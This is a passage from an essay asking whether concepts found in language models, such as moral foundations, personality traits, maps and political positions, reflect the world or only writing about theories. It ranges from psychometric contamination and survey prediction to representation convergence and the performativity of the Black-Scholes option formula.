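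Of 84 results on Schwartz's values, 76% went in the predicted direction, but this is weaker evidence against chance than it would be if the results were independent. They cover six outcomes in each of 14 models, and two of the six are composites that include the others. The percentage also doesn't reflect the size of the effects, so a slope of 0.001 in the predicted direction counts as a success.

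Counting models is fairer. Ten of the 14 got at least five of the six directions right, and the base version of Mistral-7B got all six wrong. If one coin toss decided each model's result, ten or more would succeed about 9% of the time. The transfer is probably real in some models, particularly the Llama family, but it isn't reliable.

The political question went worse, with only four of the 14 models moving in the predicted, liberal direction. Yu and colleagues suggest that a single question is a noisy measure and that assistants learn to avoid taking political positions. Such avoidance could explain why four of the seven assistant models barely moved, but not the results for the base models, three of which moved in the predicted direction and four in the opposite one.

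### Could the models have read the answers?

Models might also link care with benevolence because they were trained on texts in which psychologists say the two are related. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured 21 models' knowledge of four popular questionnaires, including the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire and a 40-item version of Schwartz's.

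When given an item and a list of the traits or values that the questionnaire measures, the models matched the item to the right trait or value almost perfectly, with an average F1 score of 0.94. They correctly filled in an item's missing key word 39% of the time. When asked to answer in a way that would produce a particular score, some of the strongest models missed it by an average of 0.1 to 0.2 points.

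The near-perfect matching doesn't require memory of the questionnaires, though Han and colleagues treat all of these results as contamination. A person who had never seen the questionnaires could match most of the items just by understanding the words. Recovering the missing key words is better evidence of memorisation, although some of those can be guessed too. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the one model that also appears in Yu and colleagues' study, had an F1 score of 0.91 and recovered 35% of the key words. Yu and colleagues used different versions of both questionnaires, so these results don't carry over exactly to their study.

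Even so, the transfer could happen without the theory being true. Steering a model towards care might make it answer like the kind of person psychologists describe as scoring high on care. Or the questionnaires may overlap in meaning. One of Schwartz's benevolence items describes someone who wants to care for the well-being of the people around him, and a conformity item describes someone who thinks people should do as they're told. A vector from authority to care would probably affect the answers to both.

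The failure on the political question favours the second explanation. The link between the binding foundations and conservatism is among the theory's most discussed claims, so a model drawing on writing about the theory should have reproduced it. The transfer mostly disappeared on this question, which shares little vocabulary with scenarios about cruelty or disobedience.

The discourse is therefore only part of the problem. Ordinary word meanings could produce much of the transfer by themselves, whether people have five moral foundations or judge everything by harm. The finding is about equally likely under both theories, so its likelihood ratio stays close to 1.

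### How many foundations do people have?

Tests on people have not settled how many moral foundations there are. Van Leeuwen, van Lissa and colleagues (2024), in *Morality as Cooperation, Politics as Conflict*, point out that the original questionnaire has low reliability and fits the five-foundation model poorly, and that researchers sometimes combine its five scales into two. The newer MFQ-2 splits fairness into equality and proportionality, which makes six foundations, and Yu and colleagues averaged the two to get back to five. How the foundations relate to one another also varies between societies. Brain imaging results are mixed, since different moral concerns activate overlapping regions but produce distinguishable patterns.

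Searching language models won't settle how many moral foundations there are, because researchers tend to find as many as they look for. Yu and colleagues looked for five and found five, and Reblitz-Richardson looked for six and found six.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues tested a rival theory, morality as cooperation. It uses game theory, the mathematics of strategic interaction, to identify seven types of cooperation and derives a type of morality from each: love of family, group loyalty, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and respect for property. Like Moral Foundations Theory, it is pluralist, but it divides morality differently. For instance, it separates loyalty to family from loyalty to a group, and returning favours from dividing things fairly, while Moral Foundations Theory puts each pair under one foundation.

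If these distinctions matter, family values and group loyalty could relate differently to politics, as could reciprocity and fairness. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found some support for both ideas in surveys from the United States, Denmark and the Netherlands. People who valued deference were also consistently more conservative. But most of the researchers' hypotheses failed, which they attribute largely to poor measures of political views. The evidence also doesn't establish that seven is the right number.

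A team could write scenarios for these seven types, build seven vectors and test them on labelled posts. The team would presumably find all seven, since a model has to distinguish stealing from cowardice to predict stories about either. By Yu and colleagues' reasoning, this would support morality as cooperation over the harm-based theory as strongly as their own result supports moral foundations theory, but it would not show which pluralist theory is right.

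### Do the foundations explain politics?

According to Moral Foundations Theory, several kinds of moral concern exist, and people's moral intuitions shape their politics. The foundations help predict how conservative people are, as Miles and Vaisey's comparison showed for care, but people's politics may shape their moral intuitions instead.

*Ideology Justifies Morality* (Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith, 2019) used two studies that questioned the same people more than once, along with a nationally representative survey. If foundations shape ideology, people's earlier moral answers should predict their later political views. According to Penn State's account of the research, the moral answers did not predict those views, while political views were two or three times better at predicting moral answers. This suggests that people adopt moral principles that suit their politics.

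Hatemi cautions that prediction doesn't prove causation. Political attitudes were also more stable over time than moral ones, perhaps partly because the surveys measured them better, which could have made them look like better predictors. Still, the result is a problem for a theory that treats the foundations as the source of ideology. A language model can't show which comes first in people's lives, because it could learn from the same text that authority goes with conservatism in either case.

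The size of the moral difference between left and right depends on how researchers ask about morality. In 2022, nearly 4,000 people in Britain and the United States compared pairs of scenarios from the Moral Foundations Vignettes and chose the act they thought was more wrong. The left's and right's rankings of 74 acts correlated at 0.94 in Britain and 0.91 in the United States. When another group of Americans compared abstract statements from the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire, liberals' and conservatives' rankings correlated at 0.37.

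Liberals and conservatives therefore seem to differ more in how they describe their moral principles than in which acts they condemn. The scenarios avoid political subjects, which may hide some disagreement, but they come closer to the quick intuitions the theory is about. The foundations explained only about a third of the variation in how wrong the acts seemed. Most of the variation was between acts that violated the same foundation.

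Yu and colleagues built their vectors from these scenarios, then measured the effect of steering with a questionnaire about principles. In people, the scenarios and the questionnaire give different results about how morality relates to politics. A language model learns from what people write, so it may well represent the principles they profess better than the intuitions they act on.

Some of the political difference may also come from whom people imagine when they answer. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* tested this by rewriting moral questions and scenarios so that the people affected were liberals or conservatives. Participants on both sides endorsed the foundations more strongly when the acts affected their own side. But conservatives still endorsed the binding foundations more than liberals did when the people affected were political moderates.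 Studies of people thus give the theory's political claim some support, though the difference is smaller and less consistent than the questionnaires first suggested.

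## When has structure recovered from language matched independent facts?

Long before language models existed, psychologists were asking whether they had measured people or only words. In the early 1960s, Warren Norman had students who knew each other well rate one another on 20 scales, such as "talkative or silent" and "responsible or undependable". The scales fell into five groups, called factors, and ratings within each group tended to rise and fall together. These factors were an early version of the Big Five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness.

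In *A Universal Conception of Personality Structure?* (1966), Frank Passini and Norman had students use the same scales to rate people they had been with for less than 15 minutes and had no chance to talk to. Much the same five factors appeared. The students couldn't have learned in that time whether a stranger gives up easily, so they must have supplied most of the structure themselves, from their ideas about which traits go together.

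A language model is in a similar position, since it learns to describe people without observing any. But Passini and Norman's result doesn't show that the students' ideas were wrong. Someone who has lived among other people for 20 years may have correctly learned that responsible people tend to persevere.

### Traits and the meanings of words

The anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade argued that raters impose this kind of structure even on people they have observed at length. Their evidence came from studies in which observers counted behaviours as they happened, such as giving advice or criticising, and later rated the same people from memory. Shweder and D'Andrade checked how closely the correlations between behaviours, in both the counts and the ratings, matched judgments of how similar the behaviours are in meaning.

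Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, report that across seven such studies, the pattern of correlations in the memory ratings matched similarity of meaning at 0.75 on average, but matched the counts at only about 0.25. If people remembered accurately which behaviours went together, their ratings should have matched the counts more closely than similarity of meaning. Shweder and D'Andrade concluded that observers with too much to remember assume that behaviours with similar names occur together. They accepted that people differ in stable ways, but denied that these differences form traits. D'Andrade had warned in 1965 that it is easy to confuse "propositions about the world with propositions about language".

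Jack Block and two colleagues replied that counting simple acts is a poor way to measure complex psychological concepts. Shweder and D'Andrade agreed but considered the objection irrelevant, because without a simple, direct record nobody could tell whether memory had distorted anything.

Romer and Revelle identified a more specific fault, which is that observers typically gave each act only one label. A man who takes over a meeting may be both dominant and extraverted, but an observer who chooses "dominant" records a 0 for "extraverted". If observers use eight labels equally often, every pair of labels will correlate at −1/7, or about −0.14, across the acts, even when the two words mean nearly the same thing. Memory ratings don't have this problem because raters score each person on every trait. The counts and the memory ratings would therefore disagree even if everyone's memory were perfect.

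To show this, Romer and Revelle had eight graduate students read 32 sentences about eight fictional men, such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting". Half of the students gave each sentence one label, and the other half rated it on all eight traits. Everyone then rated the men from memory. The immediate records matched the memory ratings at 0.45 in the single-label group, which showed the usual distortion, and at 0.91 in the other group, which did not.

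The second group's immediate ratings also matched the meanings of the words at 0.71. If meaning affects memory only through what observers notice at the time, the match between meaning and memory should be the product of the two links:

0.71 × 0.91 ≈ 0.65

The actual figure was 0.63, so there was no sign that memory had added anything. But the experiment was very small, and its participants read trait words instead of watching people. It shows how the coding could make memory look distorted. Meaning still has a large role, because it already shapes how people perceive behaviour.

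*Fact and fiction in implicit personality theory* (1987) provided better evidence because it measured real behaviour. Researchers videotaped eight discussion groups of six people, and raters counted 16 kinds of behaviour while watching the tapes. Other judges estimated how likely someone who did one of these things was to do another. Their estimates closely matched the correlations in the counts, so people's ideas about which behaviours go together were largely right.

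In *The Five-Factor Model Describes the Structure of Social Perceptions*, Srivastava rejects as disproven the view that personality structure exists only in the minds of observers. But he adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has recovered the five factors without relying on human perception. Even a study of genetic correlations relied on questionnaires that people filled in about themselves. Srivastava compares traits to colours, which depend on real wavelengths of light but also on how human vision works. On this view, the Big Five describe real differences between people, sorted into the categories that other people find useful.

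So shared meaning is one of several reasons why judgments of people correlate. Leising, Borgstede and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?*, describe five: two characteristics may have a common cause, one may cause the other, the words may overlap in meaning, raters may like some people more than others, and some raters may agree with almost anything. Their example of overlapping meaning is "punctual" and "reliable", which both depend partly on how late someone turns up. When nothing else connects the two judgments, their correlation is a product:

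correlation = (effect of lateness on "punctual") × (effect of lateness on "reliable")

Suppose lateness has an effect of 0.8 on one trait judgment and 0.6 on another. The two judgments would then correlate at 0.48 because both partly measure lateness, and a researcher who interpreted the correlation as a link between two traits would be mistaken.

### Surveys predicted from their wording

If survey questions overlap enough in meaning, a computer should be able to predict how the answers will correlate before anyone has responded. *Predicting Survey Responses* (Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues, 2014) tested this with questionnaires about leadership and work. The wording alone tells us that someone who agrees with "I like to work here" will probably also agree with "I do not want to quit this job".

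Arnulf and colleagues used latent semantic analysis, a much simpler predecessor of today's language models. It counts which words appear in which documents and compresses the counts so that words used in similar contexts end up close together. With one widely used collection of texts, it gives "doctors operate on patients" and "physicians do surgery" a similarity score of 0.80, although the sentences share no words. The researchers applied it to newspapers, the business press and press releases, and also used an algorithm based on WordNet, a database of word meanings. They then fitted an equation that predicted the correlation between each pair of survey items from the similarity of their wording.

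| Who answered | What the survey measured | Variation in correlations explained by wording | With each item's scale also known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,649 employees of a financial company | Leadership | 79% | 86% |
| 255 employees of a research agency | Leadership, motivation and work outcomes | 53% | 68% |
| 981 armed forces employees | Leadership, motivation and work outcomes | 47% | 87% |
| 5,332 business students | Personality | 0.4% | not reported |

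These figures suggest that much of what the leadership surveys seem to show about bosses and employees follows from the meaning of the questions. Many definitions of leadership include motivating people, so a survey will tend to find that good leaders have motivated employees.

However, the figures overstate how much the wording can predict, because the researchers fitted their equation to the same answers it was supposed to predict. When they added each item's scale to the equation, the predicted average correlation for every pair of scales matched the real one exactly. But any equation that can set a separate level for each pair of scales will do this, whatever the wording.

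The algorithms also couldn't reliably tell a statement from its opposite. They rated items about an unapproachable manager as very similar to items about a good one, although employees' answers to such items correlated at −0.42. The researchers therefore made the predictions negative for two scales that leadership theory associates with bad managers. This was sensible, and it gave the correct sign for 255 of the 264 negative correlations in the financial company's survey. But part of the 79% therefore came from theory and common sense.

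In the armed forces survey, predictions from the wording did little more than separate positive from negative correlations. The actual average correlations between positively related scales ranged from 0.10 to 0.68, while the predictions ranged only from 0.27 to 0.45. In the financial company, the predicted correlation between managers watching closely for mistakes and good outcomes was 0.42, but the correlation in employees' answers was 0.16.

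The algorithms failed almost completely on the personality test, even though the students' answers clearly showed the usual five factors. This counts against the idea that the Big Five are just overlapping word meanings, at least as these simple algorithms measure meaning.

The texts an algorithm learns from also matter. Arnulf, Larsen and Martinsen (2018), in *Semantic algorithms can detect how media language shapes survey responses*, found that training on the business press worked best for explaining answers about leadership, while training on ordinary newspapers worked best for motivation. The business press probably also contains the most writing about leadership theories, so some of what the algorithm learned there may have come from that writing and not from the general meanings of the words.

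### People or words?

Newer models predict survey answers much better than latent semantic analysis did. In *Language Models Accurately Infer Correlations Between Psychological Items and Scales*, Hommel and Arslan (2025) adapted a language model to predict how survey items correlate from their text alone. In their pilot study, its predictions for new material correlated with the real values at 0.71 for pairs of items and 0.89 for pairs of scales. The model did learn something about people, because they trained it on correlations from real surveys. It is harder to say how much of its success comes from that training and how much from recognising nearly identical questions.

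Psychiatric symptoms raise the same difficulty. In *The Empirical Structure of Psychopathology Is Represented in Large Language Models* (2025), Kambeitz and colleagues found that symptoms whose descriptions language models represent similarly also tend to occur together in people's questionnaire answers. Insomnia and fatigue, for example, could be close in a model because people who can't sleep get tired, but also because their descriptions overlap in meaning and diagnostic manuals list both under depression. Ravenda, Preti and colleagues (2025) suggest that the similarity of related questions may itself shape the answers. If so, matching the answers can't show that a model has learned how illnesses work. Comparing the model's structure with how patients respond to treatment would be a better test.

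Hiding what an item measures can reduce the influence of wording. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reports that models easily recognise which trait or value an established questionnaire item measures, as Han and colleagues also found. When the items were scenarios paired with responses, models identified the trait or value little better than chance, with F1 scores of 0.05 to 0.11, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

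*Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o predicted which attitudes go together in a sample of people. It did better when the statements were similar, but it also succeeded when they were about unrelated subjects. Overlapping wording can't explain the second result, so the model had learned something true about people. It may have learned this from people who expressed both opinions or from commentators who noticed that the opinions go together.

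The researchers conclude that language models capture part of the deeper structure of human beliefs. This is reasonable if "structure" means which beliefs go together, but Lakoff's theory is about why they go together. The same limit applies to *From Five Dimensions to Many*, in which Liu, Lu and colleagues gave models the Big Five answers of 816 people and had the models answer nine other questionnaires as those people would. The models reproduced the correlations between the questionnaires very accurately, but they might have done so by combining the meanings of the questions with what psychologists have written about the Big Five.

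*Deep Lexical Hypothesis* tried to recover personality traits from language more directly, by using language models to measure how personality adjectives relate to one another. It found a structure that held up across models and sets of up to 18,000 terms, but neuroticism and openness appeared only weakly and inconsistently. This suggests that people's ratings contain information about those two traits that either the models did not get from text or this method could not extract from the models.

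Accurate predictions of how people answer a questionnaire need not support the theory behind it, as astrology shows. Therapy Toronto's *ChatGPT can generate personality tests and predict people's responses* describes a study in the journal *iScience* in which ChatGPT wrote personality questionnaires based on the DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, and on an astrology textbook. The model also accurately predicted how people as a group would answer. Similar wording alone wouldn't reveal how many people agree with a statement. As *Culture Blind Leadership Research* points out, the work on leadership surveys predicts how answers are related, not how high the scores are. So ChatGPT's predictions must have drawn on information about what people tend to say about themselves, but this is no evidence that the stars affect their personalities. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT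 isn't just predicting words anymore*, the researchers caution that predicting average answers doesn't show that a questionnaire measures differences between individuals.

Even comparisons with real data can be less independent than they look. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) compares correlations between people's traits, as estimated by its model Chiron, with correlations published in the psychological literature. If Chiron's training included that literature, the two sets could agree for that reason. The paper's 15 held-out social science experiments are a stricter test, provided Chiron had not already learned their results from published papers.

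### Maps from text

The clearest matches are in geography. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark ran the names of tens of thousands of places around the world through Meta's Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal representations. The probe on the largest model accounted for about 90% of the variation in the coordinates of places left out of the probe's training.

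A probe could locate a town fairly well by recognising that it is French and placing it near the other French towns. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore held out whole countries or states from the probes' training. The probes did worse on these places, tending to get their relative positions right but their absolute positions wrong. This suggests that the models contained a real but imperfect map, and that some of the probes' accuracy came from their own training.

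Such maps don't require a large language model. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (2009), Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan estimated the relative positions of the 50 largest American cities by applying latent semantic analysis to newspapers. This works because nearby cities appear in similar contexts. Arnulf and colleagues used the same technique to show how much survey results depend on wording, so we can't tell from the method alone whether a result is about the world or about language.

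Louwerse and Nick Benesh later found that how often place names appeared together in *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* predicted the places' positions on maps of Middle-earth. Tolkien wrote consistently about his imaginary geography, so its layout could be recovered from his text. A researcher who recovered both this map and the map of American cities, with no other information, could not tell that only the American cities exist.

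### Votes

*Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) is a closer comparison for theories such as Lakoff's. Junsol Kim, James Evans and Aaron Schein prompted three language models to write from the perspectives of members of the US Congress, and trained probes to predict each member's position on the DW-NOMINATE scale. The scale uses recorded votes to place legislators who vote together near each other. Its main dimension usually separates liberals from conservatives.

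The probes predicted the legislators' positions well. Though trained only on legislators, they also predicted the political slant of news outlets when the models wrote in the style of those outlets. Steering the models along the probes' directions made their answers more liberal or more conservative.

Party membership probably explains much of the success with legislators. Democrats and Republicans in recent Congresses hardly overlap on the DW-NOMINATE scale, so a model could do quite well using only each member's party. Predicting differences within a party is harder. DW-NOMINATE scores are also freely available online, and the models may have learned some of them directly. That explanation seems less likely for the news outlets, which don't vote and so have no such scores.

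But even copied scores would be correct information about how legislators voted, as would a city's coordinates that a model learned from an encyclopedia be correct information about its location. In both cases researchers could check the model against records made without using a theory of geography or ideology to interpret what people write. Votes and coordinates are therefore independent criteria in a way that another questionnaire is not. In the leadership surveys, for instance, researchers measured employees' intention to quit by asking them about it. Records of who actually resigned would have been a better check on whether good leadership keeps people in their jobs.

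Facts also constrain what people write about places more than what they write about social theories. Readers will soon correct a travel writer who puts Chicago next to Miami, but a columnist can describe conservatives as strict fathers for years because it is much harder to show that the description is wrong. Text about places is therefore likely to contain an accurate map, even when nobody has checked a particular model. We have no comparable reason to expect text about Lakoff's theory to describe accurately how conservatives think.

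The successes are also about simpler claims. Kim, Evans and Schein's result supports the claim that the models represent political position, but it doesn't show why legislators hold their positions, because it fits Lakoff's account, the moral foundations account and the view that politicians mostly follow their party.

### Do different learners find the same concepts?

Some researchers think good learners will arrive at the same concepts because those concepts reflect the structure of the world. If they are right, finding a theory's concept in many models would be stronger evidence for the theory than it seems.

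The best-known version is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, which argues that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared model of reality. They gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture, they listed its nearest neighbours in the vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. If two out of ten neighbours match, the overlap is 0.2. Better language models had more overlap with vision models.

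But the highest overlap was only about 0.16, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether noise obscures strong agreement or the models really differ. More recent evidence is mixed. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha and colleagues learned to translate between the internal representations of different text models without any matched examples, which would be hard if the models organised language very differently. However, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues found that larger networks can score as more similar merely because of their size. Correcting for this removed much of the apparent convergence in overall structure, although each item still had similar neighbours across models.

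Under John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, a wide range of learners should discover the same concepts, because those concepts summarize the information that matters elsewhere. For example, someone far from a tank of gas can ignore the positions of its molecules and needs only a few summaries, such as temperature and pressure. In later work with David Lorell, Wentworth gives two conditions for a natural concept. The parts of the data should be independent of each other once the concept is known, and any one part should be enough to work out the concept. Under these conditions, learners that make the same predictions can translate the concept into each other's terms.

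This plausibly explains why people and machines would both have a concept of temperature. But for a language model, the parts of the data are pieces of text. Phlogiston could come close to meeting both conditions in a collection of eighteenth-century chemistry books, since it explains what the books have in common and a reader could learn about it from almost any of them. A concept can be natural for describing what people wrote even if nothing in the world corresponds to it.

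A theorem by Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, has the same limitation. They assume that hidden concepts generate text, and they prove that under certain conditions a model trained to predict the next token will represent those concepts in a simple way:

representation of text x ≈ A × log P(concepts | x) + b

According to the theorem, a model's representation of a text is approximately the log probabilities of the possible combinations of concepts given that text, multiplied by a fixed matrix and shifted by a constant. One condition is that the text leaves little doubt about which concepts produced it. The theorem helps explain why probes and concept vectors work, and it supports the realists' claim that prediction can recover more than surface patterns. But the recovered concepts are the ones that generated the text, and people can write with false concepts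 as easily as with true ones.

In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) identified the neurons in three language models that respond to each of many everyday concepts, and measured how much these sets overlapped. In the largest model, the overlap correlated at 0.79 with people's judgments of how closely the words were related, compared with 0.84 agreement among people. This is strong evidence that the model organises word meanings much as people do. It can't show that their shared categories fit the world, because the people were also judging pairs of words.

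The two larger models were almost equally close to people's judgments. That adds little evidence that models converge on reality, because all three had learned from the same text in the same order. Models from different companies are somewhat more independent, but they share much of their training text and will tend to repeat its mistakes.

Vision models provide stronger evidence because photographs don't depend on what anyone has written about the things in them. If a vision model and a language model both represent cats and dogs as similar, they may well have picked up a real similarity between the animals. But nobody can photograph strict-father morality, so Lakoff's concepts have no equally simple check. The nearest equivalent is a model trained only on records of what people do, such as how they vote, spend money and treat their children. If that model developed something like the strict-father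 concept, its agreement with language models would be much harder to attribute to text written by Lakoff's readers.

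## Can a theory change people, markets or models until they fit it?

A theory's concept could be in a language model because people think as the theory describes, or because people have written so much about the theory. Both explanations assume that this writing doesn't change people. What geographers write doesn't change where Chicago is, but people read theories about themselves, and some act on what they read. If enough conservatives learned from Lakoff's books to think of the government as a strict father, his description would become true of them. Language models would learn the concept from the same books, so its presence in a model would result from writing about the theory even though the theory was true.

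### Prophecies, loops and performances

The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. As quoted in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), such a prophecy begins with "a false definition of the situation", which leads people to behave in ways that make it true. In Merton's example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Someone who learned only of the rumour and the failure would think the rumour had been well informed.

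The philosopher Ian Hacking studied a similar process in the classification of people. In *Making Up People*, an essay in the London Review of Books, he calls people whom scientists classify "moving targets", because investigating them changes them. In *Kinds of People* (2007), he adds that these changes then alter the classification, and he calls the whole process the looping effect. One of his cases is multiple personality. As the diagnosis spread in the 1970s and 1980s, patients began to show the symptoms that doctors expected, then stranger ones, and doctors revised their picture of the disorder to match. Looping doesn't always improve a theory's fit, because people can resist or outgrow a label.

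MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, uses the word "performativity" for the effects of economics on economies. The word comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who observed that saying "I apologise" doesn't describe an apology but makes one. MacKenzie distinguishes four kinds:

- **Generic performativity:** people such as traders or regulators use the theory.
- **Effective performativity:** their use of it changes what happens.
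- **Barnesian performativity**, after the sociologist Barry Barnes: their use of it makes the world more like the theory's description.
- **Counterperformativity:** their use of it makes the world less like the theory's description.

The philosopher Mäki objects to using Austin's term "performative" for theories that change markets. Saying "I apologise" is itself the apology, whereas a theory changes a market through ordinary causes, such as traders buying and selling. He is right about the word, but the causal effect is what matters for testing a theory.

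MacKenzie prefers his terms to Merton's partly because a theory can affect people who don't believe it. A trader who thinks a pricing formula is nonsense may still have to follow it if the firm that guarantees his trades uses it to measure his risks.

### The option formula

MacKenzie's main case is a formula for pricing options. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, on or before a future date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what a simple call option should cost. Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son, developed the theory with them.

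Their reasoning starts from a dealer who has sold an option. The dealer can cancel the risk by holding the right number of shares and adjusting that number as the share price moves. A position without risk should earn only the interest on a safe loan, because otherwise traders could make easy money. This fixes the option's price:

option price = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T)

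d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

S is the share price, K is the strike price, T is the time left in years and r is the interest rate. N(d) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve is below d. σ is the share's volatility, which measures how much its price will fluctuate over a year.

Volatility is the only input that traders can't look up, since it concerns the future. But they can run the formula backwards to find the volatility that would justify an option's market price, which is called the implied volatility. Suppose a share costs $100, its options have a year to run, and the interest rate is zero. An option with a strike price of $100 that sells for $7.97 implies a volatility of 20%. An option with a strike price of $110 that sells for $6.19 implies 25%. Both options are on the same share over the same year, so the figures should agree. If the right figure is 20%, the second option should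 cost only $4.29.

The formula therefore predicts that options on the same share with the same expiry date will have the same implied volatility whatever their strike price, so a graph of implied volatility against strike price should be a flat line.

Traders looked for departures from the flat line to profit from them. In a strategy called spreading, they bought the option that was cheap according to the formula and sold the expensive one. This tended to raise the price of the first and lower the price of the second, which flattened the line. Economists tested the formula with nearly the same calculation that traders used to make money from it.

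The first modern options exchange opened in Chicago on 26 April 1973. MacKenzie's chapter in MacKenzie, Muniesa and Siu's *Do Economists Make Markets?* (2007) describes how the formula reached the trading floor. Calculators were too slow for traders who made deals by shouting and hand signals, so Black sold printed sheets of theoretical prices, at $300 a month for 100 shares. Traders carried the sheets rolled up, with only the relevant rows showing.

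The market didn't fit the formula at first. Mathew Gladstein, whose securities firm had hired Scholes and Merton to supply prices for opening day, remembers finding call options 30–40% above their theoretical value. He told Scholes that the model was a joke. Scholes consulted Merton and replied that the model was right, and Gladstein asked his firm for more money to trade on the difference. People who trusted the formula were happy to sell options at such prices. Sellers who thought the formula's prices were too low had to match those sellers' prices or lose business.

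The fit was much better a few years later. The economist Mark Rubinstein analysed a large set of Chicago prices from August 1976 to August 1978. He found that prices for pairs of options that differed only in strike price typically deviated from the formula by around 2%. The deviations fell to around 1% for options on whole stock indexes, which began trading in 1983.

The 30–40% and 2% figures come from different tests, so they don't measure a fall from one to the other. Gladstein compared prices with the formula using a volatility estimated in advance, while Rubinstein chose the volatility that made each pair of prices fit best. If every option had been too expensive by a similar margin, Rubinstein's test could have missed it. The 1973 figure is also one man's recollection, given in a 1999 interview.

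There are other reasons to doubt that option prices came to fit the formula only because traders used it. Old price records show that prices had some of the features it predicts before anyone had written it down. Some of its unrealistic assumptions also became more realistic, mostly for reasons unrelated to the formula. For example, it assumes that trading costs nothing, and commissions fell rapidly after the New York Stock Exchange ended fixed rates in May 1975. MacKenzie and Yuval Millo's *Constructing a market, performing theory* attributes the formula's success both to changes in the market and to traders' use of the theory. In the later chapter, MacKenzie calls the evidence for the second cause circumstantial and his own account a conjecture.

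### After the crash

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6%. The formula assumes that percentage changes in share prices roughly follow a bell curve, on which extreme changes are very rare. On that assumption, the probability of that day's fall in stock-index futures was about 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

When Rubinstein repeated his test with prices from after the crash, implied volatility was no longer flat but varied with the strike price. This pattern, called the volatility skew, was still present when MacKenzie wrote, about 20 years later. Its persistence helps to answer the objection that prices fitted the formula simply because the formula was correct. If the formula described the only stable way for a mature market to price options, prices should have returned to it.

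Traders set the prices of options, so by using the formula they could bring those prices into line with it, and it became a good description of their own behaviour. But the crash also showed that they could not make changes in share prices follow a bell curve, as the formula assumed.

Use of the theory may even have made the crash worse. Some investment funds relied on option theory for "portfolio insurance", a strategy meant to limit their losses. It required them to sell shares or index futures as prices fell, and when many funds do this at once, they push prices down further. The main official inquiry treated these sales as a major part of the crash. MacKenzie thinks nobody can prove this or rule it out, but if it is right, it is a case of counterperformativity, because the theory's users helped cause a fall that was practically impossible according to the theory.

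The organisation that guarantees American options trades later tried to use the same effect to make crashes less likely. It adopted a model that gives high probabilities to extreme events and used it to decide how much money traders must deposit as security. The model's estimates barely change after a shock, so the organisation doesn't have to demand huge new deposits in the middle of a crisis.

### Economics students and selfishness

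Theories of human nature would have to influence people less directly than the formula that options traders had a strong reason to use. Economic models often assume that people pursue their own interests, so economics students might come to believe this and behave accordingly. *Does Economics Make you Selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2019) lists ways that studying economics could make people more selfish, including exposure to models in which people are self-interested and "moral wiggle room", the freedom to find excuses for selfish behaviour.

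Economics students behaved more selfishly than others in several studies, but selfish people may be more likely to choose economics. Stand-Up Economist's *Are economists selfish?*, a literature review, includes research on both sides. According to one study, economists differ from other people but already did when they began studying economics. Frank and colleagues (1993) found a large difference in cooperation and some evidence that training caused part of it.

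The psychologist Adam Grant describes a study that checked whether more than 28,000 students at Swiss universities had ever donated money for needy fellow students. Among economics students, 62% had, compared with 69% in other subjects. Among new students who had not yet attended a lecture, the figures were 71% and 75%, so more than half of the seven-point gap existed before any teaching. Training could explain the rest, but the more generous economics students might also have left the subject or finished sooner. *Are political economists selfish and indoctrinated?*, which uses records of giving at the University of Zurich, attributes the difference to selection and finds no effect of economics education.

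The best way to separate the two explanations is to measure the same students before and after a course and compare them with students taking something else:

effect of the course = (change among economics students) − (change among other students)

Suppose economics students keep $6.00 of a $10 gift at the start of a semester and $6.40 at the end, while other students keep $5.50 and then $5.90. The economics students are more selfish both times, but the amount kept rose by $0.40 in both groups, so the estimated effect of the course is zero.

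Girardi and his colleagues used this approach with students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, including those in four intermediate microeconomics courses. According to Sex, Drugs and Economics (2023), an economics blog, they measured self-interest with a dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to share with another. They measured reciprocity with a trust game, in which one person sends money to another, who can send some back. Girardi reports in *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* that the courses had no significant effect on the students' preferences or policy views.

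This result counts against the popular idea that lectures on self-interest quickly make students self-interested. It doesn't rule out a slower effect. The courses lasted one semester, and students who take intermediate microeconomics have usually studied some economics already.

Studying people through text can mislead researchers about whether a theory has changed behavior. As Conversable Economist's *Maybe studying economics does not make you selfish* (2024) points out, a course might make students more willing to admit selfish motives without changing what they do. A language model trained on the students' essays would then represent them as more self-interested after the course than before, even though they treated other people the same way.

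### Can a false theory make itself true?

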